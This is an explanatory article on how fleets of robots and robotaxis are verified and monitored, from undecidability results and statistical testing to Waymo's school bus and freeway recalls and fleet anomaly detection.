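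Safety can also be proved for any number of agents without a cutoff. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) does this by searching backwards from the unsafe condition, using logical formulas that apply to any number of agents. In its example, robots attack a position defended by a cannon, and each blast is certain to hit at least one robot in range but may miss others. The defence can stop a single attacker, but if two move together, one may get through. The search is guaranteed to finish only if the agents' rules and the unsafe condition are written in a restricted form.

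### What no algorithm can decide

Parameterised verification is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, even when each unit has only finitely many states. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) traces the result to Apt and Kozen and notes that their proof needs units with identities and a fixed structure of communication. Esparza sketches the reason. If numbered robots stand in a row and exchange messages with their neighbours, each can act as one cell in the memory tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A long enough row can carry out any computation, so an algorithm that always predicted whether some robot reaches an error state could also predict whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

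The problem becomes decidable when the units have no identities, but deciding it can take impractically long. For anonymous units that communicate by broadcast, as in the aisle example, the worst-case time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials of any fixed height. The aisle example was easy only because it had three states and two rules.

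Timing also matters. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies identical robots that have no memory, send no messages and share no sense of direction. Each robot repeatedly looks at where the others are, computes a move and makes it. The number of robots is fixed, but the number of positions on the ring is unknown. In the asynchronous case, a robot may move based on an outdated view, and it is undecidable whether the robots can collide. The proof arranges 42 robots so that they simulate a simple computer and collide exactly when its program halts.

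The collision question becomes decidable if all robots look and move together at each step, or if any group of them does. In this model, the robots can start from any collision-free arrangement, so if a collision is possible at all, it is possible in a single step from one of those arrangements. A solver therefore needs to examine only one step. The question is also decidable for asynchronous robots if at most one of them is supposed to move in any arrangement. Whether the robots can reach a goal remains undecidable under all three kinds of timing.

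| Units | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state, numbered, in a row | Can any unit reach an error state, at some fleet size? | Undecidable |
| Finite-state, anonymous, broadcasting | The same | Decidable, at extreme worst-case cost |
| Finite-state, anonymous, sharing memory with a lock | The same | Decidable, in exponential space |
| Memoryless robots on a ring, asynchronous | Can they collide, at some ring size? | Undecidable |
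| Memoryless robots on a ring, synchronous or semi-synchronous | The same | Decidable, in the class NP |
| Memoryless robots on a ring, any of the three timings | Can they reach their goal? | Undecidable |

Robotaxis have most of the features that can make fleet verification undecidable: they have identities, react to their neighbours and move asynchronously. A warehouse operator can make verification easier by moving all robots in common time steps. Even when the general problem is undecidable, a proof may still exist for a particular fleet, but no general procedure is guaranteed to find it.

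### From finite-state robots to neural networks

A robot with ten states is much simpler than a car whose driving depends on camera images and a large neural network. Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type, while robots increasingly run on transformers and diffusion models. There is much less research on several learned agents together than on single agents. Some groups divide the problem with contracts, which state what each agent guarantees and what it assumes about the others, but this has not yet been done at the scale of practical deployment. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers several agents with memory in an uncertain environment. According to the paper, earlier methods lacked at least two of the features this requires, such as support for more than one agent or for unlimited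 running time.

Engineers can narrow the gap by proving less about each robot. The aisle proof requires that a robot enter only when the aisle is free and that its broadcast reach all the others at once. How the robot steers does not matter to the proof, so a small conventional program could manage permission to enter while a neural network drives. The proof would then cover permissions for any number of robots, but it would not cover a robot that misjudges its position and drifts into the aisle. Monitors on each robot would have to catch that.

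### Simulation and averages in place of proof

Statistical model checking gives up certainty in order to reach larger fleets. An analyst simulates the whole fleet many times with random events, checks each run against the requirement, and uses the share of failed runs to estimate the probability of a violation. To get within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

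independent runs. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is 18,445 runs. The size of the fleet does not appear in the formula. A fleet of 3,000 needs no more runs than a fleet of three, although each run takes longer. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, list an early use of random simulation to verify collision avoidance among a large and changing number of vehicles.

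Rare events are harder to estimate. If one run in a million ends in a violation, there is a 98% chance that 18,445 runs will show none. The estimate also applies only to the simulated system. If the simulated cars never lose their servers all at once, more runs will not show what happens when they do. Evidence from real operation avoids this problem but has other weaknesses.

Mean-field approximation goes further and drops the individual units. It follows only the share of the fleet in each state, using equations that become more accurate as the fleet grows. Let *x* be the share of robotaxis that are stuck. A moving car gets stuck by itself at rate λ, and stuck cars add *cx* to that rate by blocking others. Staff free each stuck car at rate μ. Then:

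d*x*/d*t* = (λ + *cx*)(1 − *x*) − μ*x*

Suppose a car gets stuck by itself once in 1,000 hours and staff take ten minutes to free it, so μ is 6 per hour. If *c* is 3 per hour, the share of cars that are stuck settles at about 0.03%, or one car in a fleet of 3,000. If *c* is 12, half the fleet ends up stuck. The threshold is near *c* = μ, where stuck cars begin to block others faster than staff can free them, and studying a single car would not reveal it.

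The equation cannot, however, check the rule about five vehicles in one street, because it treats every car as equally likely to block every other, wherever they are. The real number of stuck cars can also differ from the average by roughly the square root of the fleet size, here about 55. The method suits questions about the whole fleet, such as how many staff are needed to avoid general gridlock.

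### Splitting a requirement among the units

A runtime monitor checks a single run, so it avoids state explosion, but it needs observations from several units to check a fleet-level property. A robotaxi operator can collect these observations on a server, but a swarm of drones may have no reliable link to one.

*Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) divides the work of checking a requirement among monitors on the units. At each step, a monitor rewrites the requirement to separate what must hold now from what must hold later. For example, the rule that robots A and B are never in the aisle together becomes "not both now, and never both from the next step on". If A is outside the aisle, its monitor can check the first part alone and sends no message. If A is inside, the first part holds only if B was outside at that step, which A's monitor cannot observe. A's monitor passes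 this remaining check to B's monitor, which consults its own record one step later. Each monitor can report "satisfied", "violated" or "?", where "?" means that the requirement could still be satisfied or violated, given the run so far. In the paper's experiments, this method took far fewer messages than sending every observation to a central point.

The method assumes that each message arrives by the next time step, which is realistic on a car's wired network but not for drones communicating by radio. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested monitors on eight real drones outdoors. Of the 330 swarm papers they surveyed, only 8% included any outdoor experiment and 1% flew more than three drones. Every half second, each drone computed a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four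 seconds and broadcast it to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered. The team sent the drones towards the same point to force collisions, and the monitors detected all 140, on average 3.2 seconds ahead.

They managed this even though only about 60% of the messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues calculate that if a drone sends five messages in a row, at least one gets through 99% of the time. This assumes that losses are independent, but a hill or a jammer could block all five. A box that arrives after its four seconds are up is useless, which leaves the receiving drone's safety uncertain at best. The onboard computers could in theory have checked a swarm of 3,968 drones, but Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to fail well before the swarm reached that size.

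### When the monitor has to answer "unknown"

Missing messages limit what any monitor of this kind can determine. Suppose an alarm must sound when six vehicles block a street. Five have reported that they are there, and the sixth has sent nothing. It may be in the street with its report lost, or elsewhere with nothing to report. The monitor has received the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and a plain yes or no will be wrong in one of them.

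*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem. If an adversary can suppress messages, no monitor can always give a definite verdict by a deadline without ever reporting a false alarm or a false all-clear, so it must be allowed to return "unknown". Bauer and Falcone's "?" concerns future events, whereas "unknown" here can concern an event that may already have happened. The theorem does not apply if one unit holds all the evidence, if message delays have a known limit, or if the monitor can wait indefinitely.

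A monitor can detect missing reports if each vehicle numbers them, because a gap in the numbers proves that a report is lost or late. Losing the last report leaves no gap, so each vehicle also sends a regular message with its highest number so far. If that message does not arrive in time, the monitor marks the vehicle as unavailable. Each vehicle sends one of these short messages per period, however many events there are, so 3,000 vehicles with a five-second period send 600 of them a second.

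*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) tests these ideas in a simulated surveillance mission, where language models plan the tasks of three aircraft and one ground vehicle. Monitors check each robot, the squad and the whole mission. A mission verdict covers both whether the robots broke a rule and how complete the evidence is. If the evidence is incomplete, the system changes "no violation" to "unknown". A reported violation stands even then, because losing messages cannot create one.

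In the main test every robot kept to its own limits while the group broke three mission rules. The team compared three arrangements, first without faults, then with one report lost, and then with one robot jammed:

| | No fault | One report lost | One robot jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on each robot only | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central monitor that ignores gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
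| Three-level system | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

The three-level system detected no more violations than the central monitor, but it never reported a violated rule as met. The central monitor made that error nine times in four kinds of mission. Checking 1,000 simulated robots took 1.2 milliseconds, so computing time is not the obstacle here either. Choosing how long to wait before reporting a robot as silent was harder. A two-second limit produced about 2.9 false reports of silence per mission. A ten-second limit produced none, but the system then took about nine seconds to reveal jamming.

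These are controlled simulations with planted violations and faults, and the authors warn against treating the clean scores as a measure of accuracy in the field. The central monitor was also a weak baseline because it could not detect lost messages, so the result supports tracking gaps more than having three levels.

"Unknown" also becomes more common as a fleet grows. In this design, a single robot with incomplete evidence turns an all-clear for the group into "unknown". If each unit is out of contact 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, a group of four is incomplete 0.4% of the time and a fleet of 3,000 about 95% of the time. An operator would soon ignore a verdict that is nearly always "unknown". The monitor can give a more useful answer for rules that count vehicles, because the number blocking a street is at most the number known to be there plus the number that are silent.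 With three vehicles silent, which is the average here, the monitor can still clear every street where no more than two are known to be.

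## Statistical evidence from operation, and what software updates do to it

A fleet in service meets conditions that nobody thought to put into a simulator, and it builds up experience quickly. The example fleet drives 4 million miles a week, which would take one of its cars almost 58 years. If all the cars run the same software under similar conditions, an analyst can add up their miles, treat them as one very long drive, and settle questions about rare events that no test of a single car could. This gives a large fleet a clear advantage over a small one, but the advantage shrinks each time the operator changes the software.

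### The rule of three

Suppose that a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. The chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is then

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* = −ln 0.05, which is very nearly 3. After *n* miles without an event, an analyst can therefore put a 95% upper bound on the rate:

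*p* ≤ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car is safe.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years, while the example fleet needs 69 weeks. If one death occurs in that time, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet has to drive 435 million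 miles in total, which takes 109 weeks.

Miles are the wrong measure for failures with a shared cause. The chance of a server outage that stops every car probably depends on how many days pass, and hardly at all on how far the cars drive. After 69 weeks (483 days) without an outage, the rule of three shows only that outages happen less than once in 161 days, however many cars are in the fleet.

### What a new release does to the count

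The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same for all 275 million miles. The software in Waymo's school bus recall covers only 11 weeks, from the August 2025 release to the November one. The example fleet drives 44 million miles in that time. If nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7 deaths per 100 million miles, more than six times the human rate. The bound would be higher still because the August release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and Waymo may have issued smaller updates between the two releases.

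*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test evidence supports a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at its usual pace it must have passed RAND's 275 million within days. By that standard, the total can't support a reliability claim about the release now on the road.

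A small change to one part of the software can alter the behaviour of another, though discarding all earlier evidence seems too severe for an update that corrects a street name. Some operators can avoid the problem by testing each release from scratch. *Safety Case Templates* notes that this may be feasible where testing can be automated or where a realistic simulation exists, which is more likely in a warehouse than on city streets. Robotaxi companies have to find a way to use old evidence, or track events that happen often enough to measure before the next release.

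### Carrying confidence over from one release to the next

Engineers usually know something about a new release before it drives, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that describes their beliefs before the test, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify every detail of a prior, and when failures are very rare, the unjustified details can determine the conclusion.

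Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extend to road vehicles, asks for much less. Engineers state only how confident they are, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some target, ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If the cars have had no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly on the target and the rest just above *p*, the rate that the operator wants to rule out. The number of clean miles needed to reach confidence *c* is then roughly

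*n* = ln[ *c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ) ] / (*p* − ε)

Let *p* be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, let the target be a hundred times better, and let *c* be 95%:

| Confidence before driving | Clean miles needed | Time for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million | 68 weeks |
| 80% | 144 million | 36 weeks |
| 90% | 69 million | 17 weeks |
| 92% | 47 million | 12 weeks |

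An 11-week release can barely reach 95% confidence, and only if the engineers were already 92% confident before any driving. Driving adds about three percentage points, so the initial 92% has to come from other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, the track record of similar systems, and verification of the simple safety subsystem that stops the car, which engineers can analyse by conventional methods. They accept that nobody can yet prove the design of the machine-learning parts correct. A sceptic will question the 92%, because the formula doesn't show how to arrive at it.

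Zhao and colleagues also warn that a careless attempt at caution can produce overconfidence. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident in a release and pessimistically assumes that a bad release would kill someone every million miles. A week without a death almost rules out a release that dangerous, so her confidence jumps to 99.8%. If she instead assumes that a bad release is only slightly worse than the limit, a week without a death barely changes her confidence, and even 11 such weeks raise it only to about 93.5%. The milder assumption is more conservative because a slightly unsafe car is hard to tell from a safe one.

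To use an old release's record as evidence for a new one, engineers also need a belief about how the two failure rates are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) quantifies a related case in which the software stays the same but the vehicle moves to a setting with fewer adverse situations. In its example, engineers are 90% confident that the move has a favourable effect. A thousand failure-free scenarios in the old setting then replace only about 120 in the new one, and the benefit levels off as old evidence accumulates.

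So even under a favorable assumption, old experience counts for about an eighth of its actual amount. It may count for even less after a software update, because a faulty update breaks the assumption that the system is no worse than before. Waymo's August release changed how its cars predict other road users' movements, presumably for the better overall, but it also made them pass stopped school buses.

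### Counting commoner events

If deaths are too rare to verify one release, injuries are not. The newest operator comparison, by Waymo, covers the 271.3 million miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
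| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark for human drivers uses police-reported crashes and the mileage of passenger vehicles in the same cities. Waymo adjusts it for the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the benchmark's injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The Waymo figures come from federally required crash reports and include crashes regardless of fault.

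At these rates, one week of driving can give strong evidence that a new release is safer than human drivers. The example fleet would have about 15 injury crashes in a week at the human rate, and between two and three at Waymo's rate. If a new release has three, chance is a very poor explanation, because a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer in only about one week in 5,000. A moderate decline in safety is much harder to detect. Over 11 weeks, the fleet would have about 30 injury crashes at Waymo's rate. A release that raised the rate by a fifth would have about 35, but an unchanged release would have at least that many by chance about one time in six.

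*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the older, peer-reviewed version in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. An earlier study covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The fleet has since driven almost forty times that distance, through many releases, and the reduction is still about 80%. This is some of the best support for carrying crash evidence over from one release to the next, although methods changed between the studies and an average can hide a month with an unusually high crash rate.

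The main criticism, as Hawkins reported in The Verge, comes from safety advocates who call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo also chooses the benchmark and makes the adjustments. The choice of adjustment has a limited effect on the injury figure. If every human injury crash had been reported to the police, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to about 74%.

Averages for human drivers also include people driving old cars. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), addressed this by comparing Waymo with newer cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

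Some of the city figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo lists serious-injury crashes in Atlanta as 100% below the human benchmark, meaning it had none. Human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have none about 15% of the time.

Two gaps matter more when judging what an update does. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so it cannot support a claim about freeway driving. A crash count also omits dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. The school bus defect led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so it did not affect the figures in the table.

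A common event is a useful substitute for a rare one only if the two rise and fall together. Zhao and colleagues reject disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the software, as a basis for safety claims, even when they decline smoothly. Injuries are much more closely related to deaths, but the link is still uncertain because robotaxis have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but its front-to-rear crashes are only 48% below. The usual human ratio of deaths to injuries may therefore not apply to the crashes that remain.

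### Staged release as a test

A staged release works as a test. The operator widens the trial if nothing goes wrong and withdraws the release if something does. The power of this test is the probability that it detects a defect if there is one.

Thirty cars of the example fleet drive about 5,700 miles a day. Suppose a defect appears on average once per 100,000 miles. By the rule of three, applied in reverse, the cars need to drive 300,000 miles for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That takes 53 days, which is most of the 11 weeks that a release is in use. The full fleet drives 570,000 miles a day and would encounter the defect about six times a day.

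A faster schedule runs the release on 30 cars for a week, then on 300 for a week, then on all 3,000:

| Defect shows once in | Chance of a sighting after week 1 | Chance of a sighting by end of week 2 | Expected events in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 98% | over 99.9% | 399 |
| 100,000 miles | 33% | 99% | 40 |
| 1 million miles | 4% | 36% | 4 |
| 10 million miles | 0.4% | 4% | 0.4 |

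Almost all the power to detect a defect comes from the week with 300 cars. A small trial mainly limits the damage while people work out what they have seen. If a team took two weeks to recognise a defect that causes about one event per 100,000 miles, 30 cars would have about one more event in that time, and the full fleet would have about 80.

The table also assumes that one sighting is enough. Often the old release sometimes did the same thing, and the operator has to decide whether the new one does it more often. An operator who tests each week's results separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of stopping a harmless release within ten weeks, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

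One remedy is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It keeps a running score of how much better the data fit a defective release than a sound one. Suppose that sound cars wrongly pass a stopped school bus once per million miles and defective ones do it ten times. Each such event adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the score, and each million miles driven subtracts 9. For error rates of about 5% in both directions, the operator withdraws the release when the score reaches 2.9 and widens the trial when it falls to −2.9. The operator would therefore withdraw the release if two events occurred within the first 185,000 miles. If there were no events, the operator would widen the trial after 327,000 miles, which 30 cars would cover in 57 days and 300 cars in less than six.

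Conservative Bayesian methods can also guide how quickly a fleet grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator assesses only whether the fleet is likely to complete a limited upcoming period without a failure. A small fleet has little exposure in that period, so modest evidence may justify running it. Its safe operation then becomes evidence for running a larger fleet.

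A trial can reveal a defect only if the trial cars meet the conditions that trigger it. Thirty cars in a district without schools, or on the road during the summer break, could drive for months without revealing that a release mishandles school buses.

### The school bus defect

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and must wait until the signals are off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this kind of problem before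 the release.

Waymo installed the release on most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22, 33 days after the release date, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before its stop arm had retracted. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the event, but the company determined only later that it was the first known case of the defect. No cases are known from the early weeks and one occurred soon after wide deployment, as the calculation above would suggest. This may be a coincidence, because Waymo has not published how many cars had the release in those weeks.

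Also on September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. It is unclear whether this was the same event. The incident reached the press, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, when it had a single report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and judges it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Here an outsider used pooled exposure to infer that, in a fleet driving that far, the one event somebody happened to film was unlikely to be the only one.

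In October Waymo analysed why its cars were passing school buses with extended stop arms at a higher rate, and its engineers found the cause. On October 30 the company's Field Safety Committee decided on a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated the update and installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, and the company filed the report on December 10. By then every affected vehicle had the new software.

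It took 38 days from the first known event to decide on the hotfix, 56 to finish installing it and 79 to file the recall. Police or school authorities issued the 12 citations between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.4 million miles since mid-September. Thirty cars of the example fleet would have needed about two years for a 95% chance of at least one citation. The defect must have appeared more often than the citations did, since the first known event led to none. Even so, only a large trial or a search aimed at school buses had much chance of catching it early.

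### Did the fix work?

Waymo's robotaxis kept passing school buses. The Austin school district wrote that five of the incidents there happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted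 Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency keeps its total counts confidential.

"Most incidents came after the fix" could be true whether the incident rate fell, stayed the same or rose, because it doesn't account for miles driven. Between mid-September and November 17, 2025, the fleet drove about 18 million miles. In the first half of 2026 alone, it drove about 100 million. If the fix had changed nothing and NHTSA had counted incidents evenly over both periods, about 85% would have come after the fix. If the real share was 60%, the rate per mile fell by almost three quarters, while a share of 95% would mean it more than tripled.

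The statement does establish that the problem continued. Even a lower rate might not be good enough, since the law requires drivers to stop every time.

Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. Schools close for much of the summer, so the cars had few chances to commit violations in several of the months since March. A citation also requires someone to notice the violation and pursue it, and much of that depends on bus cameras. If a district changes how it reviews its footage, citations may fall even if the cars' behavior doesn't change.

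Incidents after a fix can have other causes. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (Thomas, 2026) describes a car in Austin that passed a bus after receiving advice from a remote worker in Michigan. The hotfix might have corrected the August defect completely without preventing that incident.

To get better evidence, engineers could start by replaying the recorded encounters that went wrong, using the new software, and checking that the car now stays stopped. This can show that the fix removes the known cause in those situations. To find out what happens in other situations, the operator has to count encounters with stopped school buses separately for each release and report how many ended in a violation. It has to look for violations in the same way before and after the fix. It also has to identify the cause of each violation, so that a remote worker's mistake isn't counted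 against a software change.

Waymo probably has the data. Education Week (2026) reports that its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". At 2,000 a week, eleven days without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in 1,000 encounters. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without a violation, or almost three years. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. If the company published that rate alongside its own rates from before and after the fix, outsiders could judge the fix.

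### Hotfix, rollback, halt or restriction

A hotfix addresses the cause of a problem, but engineers have to find the cause first. In the school bus case that took weeks, and the cars kept driving in the meantime. A hotfix is also a new release that has not yet been driven any miles, so the operator has good reason to install it in stages even when people are impatient.

Rolling back to the previous release is quicker, because that software already exists and has an operating record. It would have suited the school bus defect, since the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Waymo chose the hotfix instead and gave no reason in its recall report. A rollback also removes everything else that the newer release improved, possibly including other safety fixes, and it doesn't help if earlier releases have the same defect. Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026 covers software going back to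 March 2022, which left no obvious earlier version to return to.

Halting the whole fleet immediately ends the danger from the defect, but passengers then travel some other way. Waymo estimated in June that its fleet has about thirteen fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have over the same distance (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026). If that is right, and passengers make the same trips in human-driven cars, a week's halt would cause about thirteen extra injury crashes. A halt therefore makes most sense when nobody knows what the defect is or where it will appear next.

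A restriction on where or when the cars drive costs much less, and the operator only needs to know the circumstances in which the defect appears. The Austin school district, for example, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were loading and unloading. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service. Given what followed, the district's request looks reasonable, because it would have removed most of the exposure for a few hours' lost business on school days.

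Waymo did restrict freeway driving, repeatedly. According to NHTSA, one car on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. It did so again on May 19, the day after the seven Bay Area incidents and 20 days before its Safety Board decided on a recall. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began to return to freeways on June 25, nine days after the first cars received the update and four days before the last ones did.

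While a restriction is in force, an absence of incidents is not evidence that the defect is gone, because the cars don't encounter the conditions that trigger it. That evidence can only come after the restriction ends. Here the early results were probably good. The next incident in Waymo's later recall filing was on October 1, about 14 weeks after the restriction ended. In the spring, cars had entered construction zones on three separate days in just over five weeks. At that rate, 14 weeks without an incident would have been very unlikely if nothing had improved.

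However, at least eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Newer releases, different roadworks or more freeway driving might explain the change, or the filing may leave out earlier cases. On November 6 Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and a few days later three more drove into lanes closed off with cones.

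California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It filed a second recall for closed freeway lanes on November 19. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports no collisions or injuries from these events, and Waymo was still working on the remedy.

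## Detecting anomalies across a fleet

Anomaly detection can find problems that nobody has thought to count, unlike a predefined metric such as school bus violations. A program learns what telemetry normally looks like and flags departures from it. Different problems require different comparisons. A robotaxi's motor may be running hotter than it did last month, or hotter than the motors of other cars in the city today. If the whole fleet has been running hotter since the last release, comparing cars with each other won't reveal the change, so the program has to compare the fleet's temperatures before and after the release.

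### Own past, peers and the whole fleet

Suppose each of the 3,000 vehicles in the example fleet reports its motor temperature once a day. To put the vehicles on one scale, the operator subtracts a vehicle's average temperature from its reading and divides the result by that vehicle's usual standard deviation. A program flags any vehicle whose reading is more than three standard deviations from its average. If readings follow a normal distribution, the program flags a healthy vehicle 0.27% of the time, so it would flag about eight vehicles a day even if all 3,000 were healthy.

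If a new release makes every motor warmer by 0.1 standard deviations, the number of flags rises from 8.1 to 8.5 each time the fleet is read, which nobody would notice. But most of the random variation cancels in the average of all 3,000 readings. The standard error of that average is 1/√3000, or 0.018 standard deviations, so the shift is 5.5 standard errors. A shift that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million fleet readings.

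Comparing vehicles with their peers cannot detect this shift, however large, because subtracting the fleet's average from each reading also removes the shift. The fleet average, in turn, is useless for finding one bad vehicle, because a motor ten standard deviations too hot moves the average by less than a fifth of a standard error.

| What happens | Compared with own past | Compared with peers | Fleet average |
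|---|---|---|---|
| One unit drifts, but stays within its peers' range | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| One unit has been faulty since delivery | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| A release shifts every unit slightly | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The first cold week of winter | False alarms | No alarm | False alarm |

The figure of 5.5 standard errors also depends on the vehicles varying independently, but a heatwave warms them all. If weather accounts for 1% of the variance in each reading, the standard error of the average rises from 0.018 to 0.10, and the shift is only about one standard error.

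A staged release offers a way around this, because comparing vehicles that run different software can reveal a software fault. If half the vehicles run the new release and half the old, the weather affects both halves and cancels in the difference between them. The shift is 2.7 standard errors with one day's readings, and 5.5 with four days' readings if the days are independent.

### Nineteen buses in Sweden

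Rögnvaldsson, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Self-monitoring for maintenance of vehicle fleets*, tested peer comparison for four years on 19 city buses in ordinary service, each driving about 100,000 kilometres a year. For a signal such as the coolant gauge on the dashboard, it works like this:

1. Each day, a computer on the bus builds a histogram, the share of time that the gauge spent in each part of its range, and sends it to a server.
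2. The server takes a week of histograms, up to 133, and computes the distance between every pair. Identical histograms are at distance 0, and histograms with no overlap are at distance 1.
3. It sets aside the histograms of the bus under test. Among the rest, it finds the most central one, which has the smallest total distance to the others.
4. For each histogram from the test bus, it computes *z*, the share of the other buses' histograms that lie farther from the centre.
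5. It averages *z* over 30 days and flags the bus if the average is too low to be chance.

For a healthy bus, *z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the 30-day average stays near 0.5. An average of 0.3 would come up by chance about once in 14,000 times, so the average makes a small daily difference clear if it lasts.

False alarms were more common than the theory predicted. With the threshold the team used to compare methods, healthy buses should have raised alarms about one time in a thousand, but the fleet's data raised them one time in ten. Some of the excess came from real faults, and some came from buses that had spent days in a heated workshop during the Swedish winter. Those buses stayed flagged for weeks afterwards because the average covers the previous 30 days.

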